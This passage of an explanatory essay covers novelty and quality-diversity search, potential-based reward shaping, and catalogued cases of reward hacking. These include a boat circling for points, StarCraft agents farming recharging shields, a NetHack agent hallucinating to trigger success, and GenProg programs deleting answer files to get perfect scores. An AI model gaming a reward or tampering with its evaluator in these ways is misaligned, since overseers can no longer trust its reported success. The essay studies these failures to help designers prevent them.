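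The number of values used to describe a robot's behaviour matters less than the range of behaviour its environment allows. Inside the walls, the search coped with 400 values per robot because a robot that kept hitting walls could not produce many different paths. Outside the walls, the search could get lost with only two. Game-playing agents have found other ways to collect novelty rewards without making progress. *Quality Diversity Through Surprise* (2018) concludes that a search needs some push towards quality when the space is unbounded or the measure of difference is unrelated to the goal.

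### Keeping the best of each kind

Quality-diversity search makes candidates compete only with others that behave similarly. In the most popular version, MAP-Elites, the designer chooses a few measures of behaviour and divides their possible values into a grid of cells. The program assigns each new candidate to the cell that matches its behaviour, and keeps it if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the current occupant. It then picks parents from the occupied cells and repeats the process.

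In the invented maze, the cells could be squares of floor. A robot that stops 4 metres west of the start has a fitness of −0.8, but its distance to the goal is compared only with that of robots that stop in the same square. The robots in the pocket therefore cannot displace it, and its offspring may get further up the detour.

*Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) lists experiments with virtual creatures, soft robots and deceptive tasks in which quality-diversity algorithms found a better single solution than searches that aimed only for the best one. They therefore appear useful even to a designer who has no interest in variety.

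The designer of a grid must choose its limits and cell size, and a poor choice can put the crucial stepping stone in the same cell as a higher scorer. *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) applies local competition by adjusting the fitness scores, so the designer does not have to set limits in advance. It outperformed existing quality-diversity methods on standard tests, and kept its advantage when there were many measures of behaviour.

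Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023), in *Objectives Are All You Need*, protect unusual candidates without measuring variety. They split the score into parts, for example the progress towards the goal that a robot makes in each region of the maze. To choose each parent, the program puts the parts in a new random order, keeps only the candidates that do best on the first part, then of those keeps the ones that do best on the second, and so on.

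Suppose one region of the invented maze is everything west of the pocket. A robot that stops 4 metres west and 4 metres north has moved about 3.2 metres closer to the goal since entering that region. A robot in the pocket has made no progress in that region, so the robot on the detour beats it whenever the western region comes first.

Boldi and colleagues ran each method ten times on a deceptive maze. Selection using the undivided score never solved it, whereas selection using the divided scores did, and faster than MAP-Elites. Dividing the score by time instead of place also worked well. The parts add up to the original distance score, so the difficulty came largely from adding them before selection. This weakens the case for abandoning the objective, though it does not show that every deceptive score can be usefully divided.

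### Evolving the score along with the robots

A designer who suspects that a score is deceptive could also let the computer look for a better one. Sipper and colleagues tried this with SAFE, which evolves two populations of 200. One contains robot controllers. The other contains objective functions, each made of two weights between 0 and 1:

score = a / (distance to goal) + b × novelty

Every objective function scores every robot, and each robot keeps its highest score. Sipper and colleagues also had to score the objective functions. They first rewarded those whose scores agreed with the distance to the goal, but this led robots into dead ends again. They then rewarded objective functions only for having weights different from those of the others.

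They ran each method 500 times on two mazes. The last row uses a single fixed objective function with both weights set to 0.5.

| Method | Easier maze, runs solved | Harder maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to goal | 0 | 0 |
| Random search | 9 | 0 |
| Novelty | 322 | 10 |
| SAFE | 328 | 17 |
| Fixed equal mix | 307 | 17 |

The distance score did worse than drawing controllers at random. SAFE and novelty search did about equally well, and the difference of 17 to 10 in 500 runs could easily be chance. Evolving the objective function did not clearly improve on the fixed mix.

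This is probably because SAFE selected robots in much the same way as the fixed mix. Neither term in the formula can be negative, so a robot's score is always highest when both weights are 1. Each robot keeps its highest score, so an objective function with both weights near 1 determines the fitness of almost every robot. Rewarding unusual weights probably keeps some of these functions in the population. Setting both weights to 0.5 instead of 1 halves every score but leaves the ranking unchanged.

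Both may also have been close to pure novelty search. A run stops once a robot gets within 2 cells of the goal, so before then the distance term is less than 0.5, and at 20 cells it is at most 0.05. Novelty is an average distance in cells and is likely to be much larger. The distance term would then matter mainly when comparing robots that are almost equally novel.

A more recent method, *SCOPE* (2026), evolves objectives for hard combinatorial problems and checks each one in an actual search. Novelty counts only among objectives that pass this check. *SCOPE* compares objectives by how they rank a fixed set of test solutions, so a formula that looks different but gives the same ranking as another does not count as new. SAFE compared only the weights, so it would have treated the equal mixes at 0.5 and 1 as quite different.

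### Stepping stones in a recent test on program code

Current work generally combines novelty with performance. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from pure novelty search, where finding new behaviour is itself the goal. According to *MadEvolve* (2026), quality-diversity archives have also become a core part of systems that use language models to evolve programs.

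In *Loreley*, Chen (2026) tested whether such an archive helps. Language-model agents edited the code of Zstandard, a widely used compression program, to make it compress data faster. One method chose versions to edit from a quality-diversity archive, another always edited the best version so far, and a third always edited the original code. Each method had 48 attempts in each of seven matched trials, and Chen measured the winners on data the agents had never seen.

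| Version edited next | Average gain in speed | Trials with a gain of at least 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| The best so far | 0.96% | 7 of 7 |
| One from the archive | 0.82% | 6 of 7 |
| The original | 0.50% | 2 of 7 |

The differences between the archive and the other two methods were too small to rule out chance. The archive did preserve stepping stones, because four of its seven winners had an ancestor that keeping only the best version would have discarded. But this did not lead to faster programs within 48 attempts.

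That is a very short search compared with the tens of thousands of robots tested in the mazes. Compression speed may also be much less deceptive than distance in a maze, because many small improvements can add up. The schedule also favoured the method of editing the best version. That method made one edit at a time, so a winner could build on up to 47 earlier edits, while the archive method worked in batches of four and could build on at most 11.

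## A bicycle that rides in circles: progress rewards and potential-based shaping

In the mazes, robots failed because moving closer to the goal was a bad first step. A learner can also fail when moving closer is right, if it can earn the reward for doing so repeatedly. Reinforcement learning with a reward at every step is especially prone to this. Adding rewards for intermediate progress is called reward shaping.

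### Circles around the starting point

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. Their algorithm, a version of Sarsa, estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring and corrects the estimate after every step.

In the first experiments, the agent received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away from it. It learned to ride around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, which earned it a reward on half of each circle. These circles were also easy to ride, because a bicycle is very stable in circles of a certain size.

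Riding in circles can earn more than reaching the goal. Suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away, the agent earns one point for every metre it gets closer and loses nothing for moving away, and the trial ends when it arrives. Riding straight there earns 1,000 points. A circle with a radius of 30 metres takes the bicycle about 60 metres closer and then 60 metres back, so each lap earns about 60 points. The circling bicycle passes 1,000 points on its 17th lap, after about 3.2 kilometres.

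The straight route earns about three times as much reward per metre as circling. Circling earns more in total only because the trial ends when the bicycle arrives, whereas a circling bicycle can keep collecting reward. Longer trials therefore make this reward riskier to use, although they made maximum distance a safer measure for the rocking body.

### A robot that shuttled along a straight stretch

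Vamplew (2004), in *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning*, ran Sarsa on board a small Lego robot. In one task, the robot was supposed to follow a marked path and was rewarded for staying on it. It could go forward, turn left or turn right, but it had no reverse action, so driving forward along the path seemed to be the only way to keep getting the reward.

But the robot could zigzag slowly backwards by alternating two of its actions. It learned to drive back and forth along the straight first part of the path, which avoided the bends.

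The robot got an extra reward for choosing the forward action because its few sensors could not measure its position along the path, which would have been the obvious thing to reward. An invented example shows why the size of this special-case bonus matters. Each step on the path earns 1 point, and each forward action earns the bonus.

| Behaviour over ten steps | Forward actions | No bonus | Bonus of 0.5 | Bonus of 4 |
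|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttles on the straight stretch | 2 | 10 | 11 | 18 |
| Follows the whole path | 7 | 10 | 13.5 | 38 |
| Drives straight on and leaves the path | 10 | 0 | 5 | 40 |

Without the bonus, shuttling and following the path score the same, and shuttling scores higher if the robot sometimes slips off at a bend. A small bonus makes following the path score highest, but with a large one, ignoring the path scores higher. The designer therefore has to know roughly how often a good robot drives forward before choosing the size of the bonus.

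### A two-state loop in numbers

In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the bicycle's problem to four positions in a row, with the goal beyond the last. Each move between positions loses 1 point and the final move into the goal earns 100, so riding straight to the goal from the first position earns 97.

To speed up learning, a designer might add 3 points for each move to the right and nothing for each move to the left. A move right then gains 2 points and a move left loses 1, so riding from the first position to the second and back gains 1 point. The direct route scores 106 points. Making one loop first raises the score to 107, and making ten raises it to 116. Another loop always adds a point, so there is no best time to go to the goal.

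Many learning algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying each one by a factor γ (gamma) for every step of delay. With γ at 0.99, shuttling forever is worth about 51 points and going straight to the goal about 103, so going to the goal is better. With γ at 0.999, shuttling is worth about 501 and the goal about 106. Shuttling becomes the better strategy once γ rises above roughly 0.995. A bonus that is harmless in one training run can therefore ruin another that differs only in how much it discounts later rewards.

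### Charging for the way back

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a general way to add guidance without creating such loops. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(s), called its potential, which should be higher in more promising states. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, it receives the additional reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

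Without discounting, γ is 1 and the agent's shaping reward equals the change in potential, so a fall in potential cancels the reward from an equal rise.

The rewards from successive steps largely cancel. Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted additions are

- γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

Every term that involves s₁ or s₂ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. For a trial of *N* steps, all that remains is

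added total = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Without discounting, the rewards added by potential-based shaping sum to zero over any loop that returns to its starting state. A bicycle riding in circles would therefore lose all the reward it gained for moving toward the goal when it moved away again.

In Klassen's example, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9. Moving right still adds 3 to the reward, but moving left now subtracts 3.

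| Route from the first position | Original reward | Bonus for moving right only | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One loop, then the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Ten loops, then the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 |

The last column is 9 points higher than the original reward in every row, so it keeps the original order. The agent still gets an immediate reward for moving right, long before it first sees the goal.

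### What the theorem guarantees

Ng and colleagues proved that this kind of shaping does not change which policies are optimal. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected total reward from every state.

The proof is short. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the equation

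Q(s, a) = expected value of [R + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

where *R* is the immediate reward and the maximum is over the actions available in the next state. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides. On the right, also add γΦ(s′) outside the maximum and subtract Φ(s′) inside it, which changes nothing because γ multiplies the maximum:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = expected value of [R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

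The first three terms in the brackets are the original reward plus *F*, so the equation has the same form as the first one, with the shaped reward in place of *R* and Q − Φ in place of *Q*. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, the state's potential. If two actions were worth 40 and 50 in a state with a potential of 30, they are now worth 10 and 20, and the second is still better by 10.

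Klassen points out that the same subtraction applies to any policy, not just an optimal one, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. This matters because few learners find the best policy exactly.

The guarantee has conditions. The potential must depend only on the state, so the state has to contain whatever the designer wants to reward. The version that Klassen presents covers a finite set of states. Without discounting, it also needs an end state that the agent cannot leave and where it earns nothing more, and every policy must eventually get there. The potential of that end state has to be zero. (Klassen's row of positions gives the goal 9, but subtracting 9 from every potential puts this right without changing any of the rewards.)

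Ng and colleagues also showed that their formula is necessary when the designer knows nothing more about the problem. Any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive number, may then lead to a worse policy. Vamplew's forward bonus has a different form but worked because it suited that robot and that path. A designer who adds such a bonus relies on facts about the task that the theorem does not require.

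The proof holds whether or not the original reward is a good one. If the optimal policy was an exploit before shaping, it will still be optimal afterwards, and the agent may find it sooner.

### Choosing the potential

The ideal potential is the value of each state under the optimal policy. Every state would then have an optimal shaped value of zero, and the agent could find the best action by looking only one step ahead. Anyone who knew those values would not need to train the agent, but a rough estimate can still help.

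In an experiment by Ng and colleagues, a robot moving on a grid loses 1 point per step. Its moves go as intended 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated the value as minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8, and used this estimate as the potential. A robot 8 squares away therefore has a potential of −10. They also tried half of this estimate.

In a second task, the robot had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was

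Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

where *n* is the number of subgoals completed and *t* is an estimate of how many steps a direct trip to the goal would take. If *t* is 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag. The flags serve the same purpose as the waypoints that Woolley and Stanley placed in their mazes. A robot cannot earn the 8 points twice by returning to a flag, because the state includes which flags it has already collected.

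### The potential where a trial ends

Many learning problems have several possible endings. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the potentials of the end states can then change which policy is best, and gave a small example with two of them:

| End state | Real reward | Potential | Shaped reward for entering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000γ |
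| Second | 100 | 10 | 100 + 10γ |

The second ending is better, but the shaped reward favours the first whenever the discount factor γ is greater than 10/99, or about 0.1. In practice, γ is nearly always much higher.

Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last step. This does not help, because the states just before the two endings could have the same imbalance in potential. The solution is to set the potential to zero in whatever state a trial stops. The last step then cancels the potential the agent has built up, so an agent that has reached a potential of 50 gets a final shaping reward of −50. The state can keep its usual potential in trials that pass through it without stopping.

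This matters in practice when a task has a fixed time limit. Whichever state the agent is in when time runs out counts as an end state, so a single task can have thousands of them.

The same problem affects agents that learn together. Grześ uses a two-player game that ends with a shared payoff of 10, 9 or −10, where the players get −10 if they fail to coordinate. If the −10 ending is given a potential of 30 and the other endings zero, then without discounting, failing to coordinate is worth 20 to both players, and neither has a reason to change strategy.

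### Why evolutionary search gets no guidance

Evolutionary search usually uses only the total reward for a whole trial, so shaping affects it only through the telescoping sum. The next table uses the invented maze again, with the robot starting 10 metres from the goal. The potential is minus the distance to the goal in metres, there is no discounting, and reaching the goal earns 100.

| Where the robot stops | Real reward | Added total if the final potential is zero | Added total if the final potential is kept |
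|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| At the end of the pocket | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| On the detour, 4 m west and 4 m north | 0 | 10 | 2.8 |
| At the goal | 100 | 10 | 10 |

With the final potential fixed at zero, the total added to each robot's score is −Φ(s₀). All the robots start in the same place, so they all receive the same 10 points and their ranking doesn't change. Shaping therefore preserves the winner, as guaranteed, but leaves the bootstrap problem unsolved.

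The final potential is the part of shaping that can guide evolution, but Grześ removes it to preserve the optimal policy. Keeping it gives selection differences in fitness to act on, but the resulting fitness, shown in the last column, is the deceptive function from the maze, 10 minus the distance to the goal. Similarly, using a body's position along a line as its potential gives signed net displacement, so the rocking body scores zero.

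A reinforcement learner avoids this dilemma because it uses each reward when it arrives. Wiewiora explains why in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. A learner that receives potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that receives no extra rewards but starts with the potentials added to its estimates of each action's value. The two learners also behave identically under a broad class of methods for choosing actions. Shaping is therefore equivalent to starting with better estimates. A population scored on whole trials has no such estimates, and the closest equivalent would be to start it with better candidates.

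Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the ranking, but it can still affect the search. Some evolutionary programs give parents offspring in proportion to their scores. Two robots that score 1 and 2 would get offspring in the ratio 1 to 2, but adding 10 points to each makes the ratio 11 to 12, which almost removes the better robot's advantage. In the update rule that Salimans and colleagues used, adding a constant to every score doesn't bias the update in any direction on average, but it adds noise unless the program first subtracts the average score.

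The added total also varies if robots start in different places. A robot that starts 20 metres from the goal gets 20 points and one that starts 5 metres away gets 5, purely because of where they started. Testing all the candidates from the same set of starting places removes this unfair advantage.

### Using the final potential safely

A designer can still use the final potential to guide evolution if its range is small enough. For example, the robot that must carry objects to a nest could score one point for each object delivered, plus a final potential between 0 and 0.9 that depends on how close it has brought the next one. A robot with two deliveries then always beats a robot with one, and among robots that have delivered nothing, the one that has brought an object closest to the nest ranks first.

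Unlike a bonus for every approach, this term cannot outweigh a real delivery, and a robot gains nothing by carrying an object back and forth. It can still be deceptive within each level, as distance was in the maze.

Averaging makes the limit stricter. If the score is the average of ten trials, one extra delivery adds only 0.1, so the potential has to vary by less than 0.1 to preserve the order.

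Discounting also causes trouble because it shrinks the penalty for being far from the goal as time passes, so a robot can improve its score by wasting time. With γ at 0.99 and minus the distance as the potential, a robot that stops 20 metres from the goal after 10 steps has a discounted final potential of about −18. One that stops 50 metres away after 200 steps has about −7, and so ranks higher. A fitness function that uses this sum should leave the discount out.

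### Recent work on making shaping useful

The theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but not that it speeds up learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the usefulness of shaping depends on the learner's initial estimates and on the task's own rewards. They also derive how adding a constant to the potential can make shaping more effective without changing which states have higher potential.

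In an invented example of this effect, an agent is 100 metres from its goal and γ is 0.99. The table gives the shaping reward for one step under two potentials that differ only by a constant.

| Step | Φ = −distance | Φ = 100 − distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m closer | 1.99 | 0.99 |
| No movement | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 m further away | 0.01 | −0.99 |

Suppose the agent's value estimates all start at zero, and it usually takes the action with the highest estimate. With the first potential, standing still earns a point, so the agent may stand still many times before it tries anything else. With the second, only moving closer gets a higher estimate than an untried action. A task that subtracted 1 point per step would correct the first potential in the same way, so a designer cannot judge a potential without looking at the other rewards.

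Exploration bonuses reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, much as novelty search does. These bonuses can distract the agent from its task, so researchers have converted them into forms that preserve the optimal policy. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that the earlier conversions are effectively unsuitable for complex tasks that have long trials and require a lot of exploration.

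One likely reason is that the earlier methods need the discounted total of the bonuses to be the same whatever the agent does, so later penalties must cancel any bonus the agent earns. With γ at 0.99, a single penalty 1,000 steps after a 1-point bonus would have to be about 23,000 points to cancel it. Few learning algorithms would work well with a penalty that large.

The paper's own method, ADOPS, lets the total depend on the agent's actions while preserving the set of optimal policies. It helped agents make better use of exploration bonuses in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which points are extremely rare. A total that varies between policies could in principle also help evolutionary search distinguish between failed candidates. But preserving the optimal policies doesn't guarantee that the ranking of the others is preserved, and early in a search, selection depends on how the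 failures are ranked.

### When a language model writes the reward

Language models write the reward functions in *R²E* and *EvoNav*, but a progress reward they write can still be one-sided. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the collection by Lehman and colleagues, contains 26 accounts from across machine learning. They include several kinds of learner that exploited a flawed reward. Dharna and colleagues conclude that models trained on internet-scale data have not solved the problem and can make it worse. Like the earlier collection, this one does not show how often such exploits happen.

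Potential-based shaping could limit the damage when a language model designs a reward badly. The model would write only the potential, and a fixed program would turn it into rewards and set the potential to zero at the end of each trial. If the model then gave a high potential to a useless state, training might take much longer, but the best policy would not change. If the model wrote the reward freely, the same mistake could make staying in the useless state the best policy.

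This would protect only the training of each robot. If circling raises the whole-trial score used to rank the reward functions, the search will favour whichever potentials help robots learn to circle soonest.

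## Games whose points can be collected in a loop

Researchers who train agents to play video games often use the game's score as the reward. People bring their own idea of what a game is about, but an agent has only the points to learn from. The bicycle could earn its reward repeatedly because it was not penalized for riding away. Many games also let an agent keep collecting points because targets reappear, shields recharge and new monsters arrive.

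Dharna and colleagues describe four agents that learned to stay near a source of points they could collect repeatedly. The researchers asked for stories through their own networks and on social media, and approached some researchers directly. They wanted examples of behaviour that had surprised its creators, especially if it might seem unsafe, but mostly left out staged tests of whether a model will deceive or threaten people. Of the 26 accounts in their collection, 16 are new reports from the researchers involved, and 10 come from interviews, papers and blog posts.

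### A boat race without a finish

The oldest of the four cases is from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which most people would try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI used this score as the reward, assuming that it would reflect performance in the race.

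The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that it arrived just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average the agent scored 20% more than human players. Circling also scored more than was possible by finishing the course normally, so even a more skilful agent would have scored less by racing.

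OpenAI did not report a fix, but suggested having agents imitate human players, asking people to rate the agent's runs, or inferring a sensible goal from many similar games. It warned that the last method could carry over a wrong lesson, such as that driving off the road hardly matters. A simpler fix would be to count each target only once per race, just as Lenski and colleagues' digital organisms could earn each reward only once. DeepMind (2020) treats the target points as a shaping reward that changed which policy was best because it was not potential-based.

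### When circling pays more than finishing

Suppose an agent can finish a race in 200 steps and earn 50 points, which ends the trial, or it can circle and collect 1 point every 10 steps. Without discounting, circling pays more once the trial lasts longer than 500 steps. In general, a reward of *r* every *k* steps overtakes a single reward of *R* after

k × R / r steps

With a discount factor γ, the finish is worth γ²⁰⁰ × 50, and circling is worth γ¹⁰ + γ²⁰ + γ³⁰ and so on until the trial ends.

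| Discount factor γ | Finishing | Circling for 300 steps | Circling for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 50 | 30 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 40.9 | 25.8 | 62.9 |
| 0.99 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.5 |

In the first two rows, whether circling or finishing is better depends on the length of the trial. In the last row, circling is better even in the short trial, because the finish is so far away that discounting removes 87% of its value, while the first points from circling arrive almost immediately.

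In Klassen's example strong discounting favoured the goal, but that goal was only four moves away. If the finish here were 100 steps away instead of 200, it would be worth 18.3 points with γ at 0.99, and circling would be worth less however long the trial lasted. So a designer cannot make a loop safe just by changing the discounting in one direction. An evolutionary search that ranked agents by their total points belongs in the first row, where shortening the trial or raising the prize for finishing helps.

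### Shields that recharge

An agent may be able to collect points in a loop and still reach the goal. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate learning agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's built-in program controls the enemy. The goal is to win as often as possible, and running out of time counts as a defeat. Researchers can reward only the result, but by default the agents also earn points for damaging and killing enemies.

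Some enemies are Protoss, a race whose units have shields. An attacker must remove the shield before it can damage the unit's health, and the shield recharges if the attacks stop. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to pass up chances to kill Protoss units, let the shields recover, and then damage them again.

The usual settings determine how strong the incentive to collect points in a loop is. Agents earn 1 point for each point of health or shield they remove. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* lists the other rewards as 10 points for a kill and 200 for a win. The program then rescales the total so that a perfect battle should be worth 20, although *SMAClite* (2023) notes that recharging can push it higher. In one battle, three units called Stalkers face five Zealots, each with 100 points of health and 50 of shield.

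| What the agents do | Points | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all health and shields once | 750 | 15 |
| Kill all five Zealots | 50 | 1 |
| Win the battle | 200 | 4 |
| Let one shield recharge fully and remove it again | 50 | 1 |

Four full recharges are worth as much as the win. The agents can also collect the points from recharges first and win afterwards, but each wait takes time and gives the Zealots more chances to hit back.

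*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports what looks like the same exploit in this battle. The agents first learned to win almost every time, but with more training their total reward rose quickly while their win rate fell. This is stronger evidence than a recollection, and other researchers can easily check for the same pattern because the program already records wins separately from reward.

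### The same formula in other battles

This loop cannot occur in a battle between Marines, because they have no shields and do not heal by themselves. Each Marine has 45 points of health, and the agents can remove each point only once.

It has a different weakness there. When 27 Marines fight 30, winning earns only about 2.2 of the 20 points. *JaxMARL* (2023), which describes a faster set of similar battles, reports that agents acting at random already get about 10 points.

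In another battle, the damage reward stalled learning. Six friendly Zealots face 24 small, fast Zerglings, and the best plan is to move to a narrow passage first so that the enemy cannot surround them. The agents earn nothing for moving there but can earn points for damage by attacking at once. Samvelyan and colleagues found that their agents generally took the damage points instead of moving to the passage. Their best method had a median win rate of zero over 12 runs, although one run reached 75%. They attributed this to the lack of directed exploration.

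A designer can look for loops before training by calculating the most points each reward could give in total. The damage reward for 30 Marines cannot exceed 1,350 points, while for five Zealots it is limited only by the length of the battle. This check requires knowing the game as well as the reward formula. Dharna and colleagues similarly think the boat would probably not have learned to circle if the course had no lagoon or the targets had been in slightly different places.

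### What followed the StarCraft repair

Dharna and colleagues say that researchers patched the shield exploit but don't explain how. The public version seems to have remained vulnerable, since the falling win rates date from two years after its release. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / oxwhirl/smac issues and pull requests*, a public index of the project's bug reports, lists a proposed change called "Prevent positive reward for allowing enemies to heal" as still open. The change's title suggests that agents could earn points for the healing itself, as well as for the damage they did afterwards.

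The battles in *JaxMARL* have no shields, and half of the possible reward is always for winning. Its designers removed shields for simplicity, reasoning that they recharge only after 10 seconds out of combat and so would rarely recharge in a short battle. That may be true of ordinary play, but agents that earn points for waiting can make recharging common.

The StarCraft agents also found a way to avoid the task. Jakob Foerster, another member of the project, recalls that rewards were rising and training seemed to be going well. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run outside the area where they controlled their units. StarCraft's built-in program then took over and fought competently. The researchers changed how the software handled the boundary so that the built-in program could no longer take over.

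Dharna and colleagues say this happened after the shield repair, but Foerster says it happened in the first experiments, which had no reward for damage. It is therefore poor evidence that closing one loophole leads agents to exploit another. It does show that removing the intermediate rewards is not always enough. The reward measured winning correctly, but the researchers wanted the learning agents to do the fighting.

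### Monsters that keep arriving

The dungeon game NetHack shows why designers still use such scores. The player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and bring it back to the surface, an achievement called Ascension. This is so rare that rewarding it alone brings back the bootstrap problem. Researchers have therefore commonly trained agents on the game's score, which includes points for killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper.

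In a 2021 NetHack competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters as they came, without trying to get much further. Dharna and colleagues report no fix for this behaviour.

The danger of going deeper makes the loop more attractive. Suppose an agent can earn another 200 points by camping until the trial ends. Going down a level earns 50 points at once, but half the time the agent soon dies and earns nothing more. If it survives, it can camp on the new level for the same 200 points. Going down is worth 50 + 0.5 × 200 = 150 points on average, so camping is better. Doubling the reward for going down would only make the two options equal.

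Some camping may be a useful intermediate step, because killing weak monsters makes the character stronger. But camping keeps raising the score long after the character is strong enough to leave.

### New screens without new places

The fourth agent played *Pokémon Red*, in which the player explores a large world, catches creatures and defeats a series of opponents. Tens of thousands of actions can pass between major rewards, so Peter Whidden added a reward for reaching unfamiliar screens, rather like novelty search within a single game. The program stored small copies of earlier screens. When the current screen differed enough from all of them, the agent earned a reward and the program stored that screen too.

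Rewarding the agent for reaching new screens worked well at first, and it quickly left the starting room. It then stayed in one part of the first town, where animated water and flowers and walking characters kept combining into screens that counted as new. Collecting rewards there was easier than travelling to the next town.

The boat scored by hitting the same targets in the lagoon repeatedly, but this agent could keep earning rewards without earning one from the same screen twice. If three characters can each stand in 10 places and the water has 4 frames of animation, the game can show 10 × 10 × 10 × 4 = 4,000 different screens without the agent going anywhere. Counting each item only once would stop the boat's loop, but it gives little protection when the game can keep producing new items.

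Whidden raised the amount by which a screen had to differ before it counted as new. The agent stopped earning rewards from the animations and began to explore the rest of the map. Suppose the animations change up to 12 of a screen's 90 tiles, and entering a new street changes 60. A threshold of 30 tiles would then reward the agent for entering the street but not for watching the animations.

| Tiles that must differ | Watching the water | Entering a new street | Cutting down one tree |
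|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | rewarded | rewarded | not rewarded |
| 20 | not rewarded | rewarded | not rewarded |
| 70 | not rewarded | not rewarded | not rewarded |

The right threshold depends on how much of the picture moves, so a setting that works in a game with a still background can fail in this one. The last column shows a limit of the method. In *Pokémon Red*, a small tree can block an important path, but removing it barely changes the screen. An agent rewarded for screen changes would get its reward only after walking through to the new area.

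Another fix would be to give the agent a list of the objects on the screen instead of the pixels, so that a moving flower would still be listed only as a flower. Dharna and colleagues warn that the agent might then find ways to keep changing the list.

### More capable players

As of 2026, game-playing AI has advanced beyond these historical results. Learning systems have long beaten the best human players at many games, including Go and poker, and by 2019 one had reached grandmaster level in the full game of StarCraft II. Developers now also build agents on large models trained on text, images or video from the internet, so the agents start with much broader knowledge.

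More capable agents can have this problem too. In 2024, Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained a NetHack agent with rewards based on a language model's judgement of what looked like progress. The task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. The program recorded a success in 40% of trials, which was unprecedented, but the agent never left the first level. It ate a yellow mold that made its character hallucinate, so that monsters kept changing appearance. When one next to it looked like the Oracle, the program counted the task as complete. Earlier algorithms had not found this trick, and the researchers suspected that the agent found it because it explored better.

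An agent trained on *Minecraft*, a building game, shows that more skill can sometimes help. OpenAI first taught it to imitate videos of people playing, then rewarded it for obtaining useful items. A glitch in the recipe menu could put an item in the inventory without the agent making it, and the agent still earned the reward. The agent learned to use the glitch to get a crafting table, but the table was useless, so the agent could not go on to make a pickaxe.

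A version that OpenAI had trained to imitate only the first few minutes of play did not exploit the glitch. People nearly always make real tables and tools in those minutes, so this agent could already make them and went on to earn the larger rewards for mining. Using the glitch would still have earned it an immediate reward, but it would have lost those later ones.

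## Programs evolved against an automatic evaluator

Evolutionary search can also write and repair ordinary software. Each candidate is then a program, and the evaluator that runs and scores it is usually a program too. A program can do things that a simulated creature cannot, such as deleting files or changing what a command means, and some of these actions raise the score.

GenProg, an early system of this kind, repaired faulty programs. A programmer wrote a set of tests, and programs that passed more tests got more offspring. Lehman and colleagues describe a trial by MIT Lincoln Labs on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg evolved a program that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because it had no numbers out of order.

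In another experiment, text files held the correct answers, and a program scored higher the closer its output came to them. After several generations, many plainly broken programs suddenly received perfect scores. One candidate had deleted the files when it ran, which left the test with nothing to compare, so it gave perfect scores to that candidate and all its peers. A third project limited the processor time a candidate could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because sleeping uses no processor time.

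The researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour. The empty list is the easiest problem to fix. If the test checks that the output contains the same numbers as the input, as well as that they are in order, only a program that sorts can pass. A better comparison would not have stopped programs from deleting the answer files, so the evaluator has to keep the answers where no candidate can reach them.

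### Using a language model to vary programs

GenProg made its changes more or less blindly. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, has a language model make them instead. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, describe the loop that such systems share:

1. Choose a parent from the stored programs, favouring high scores.
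2. Put its code into a prompt, with a description of the problem.
3. Ask the language model for an edit.
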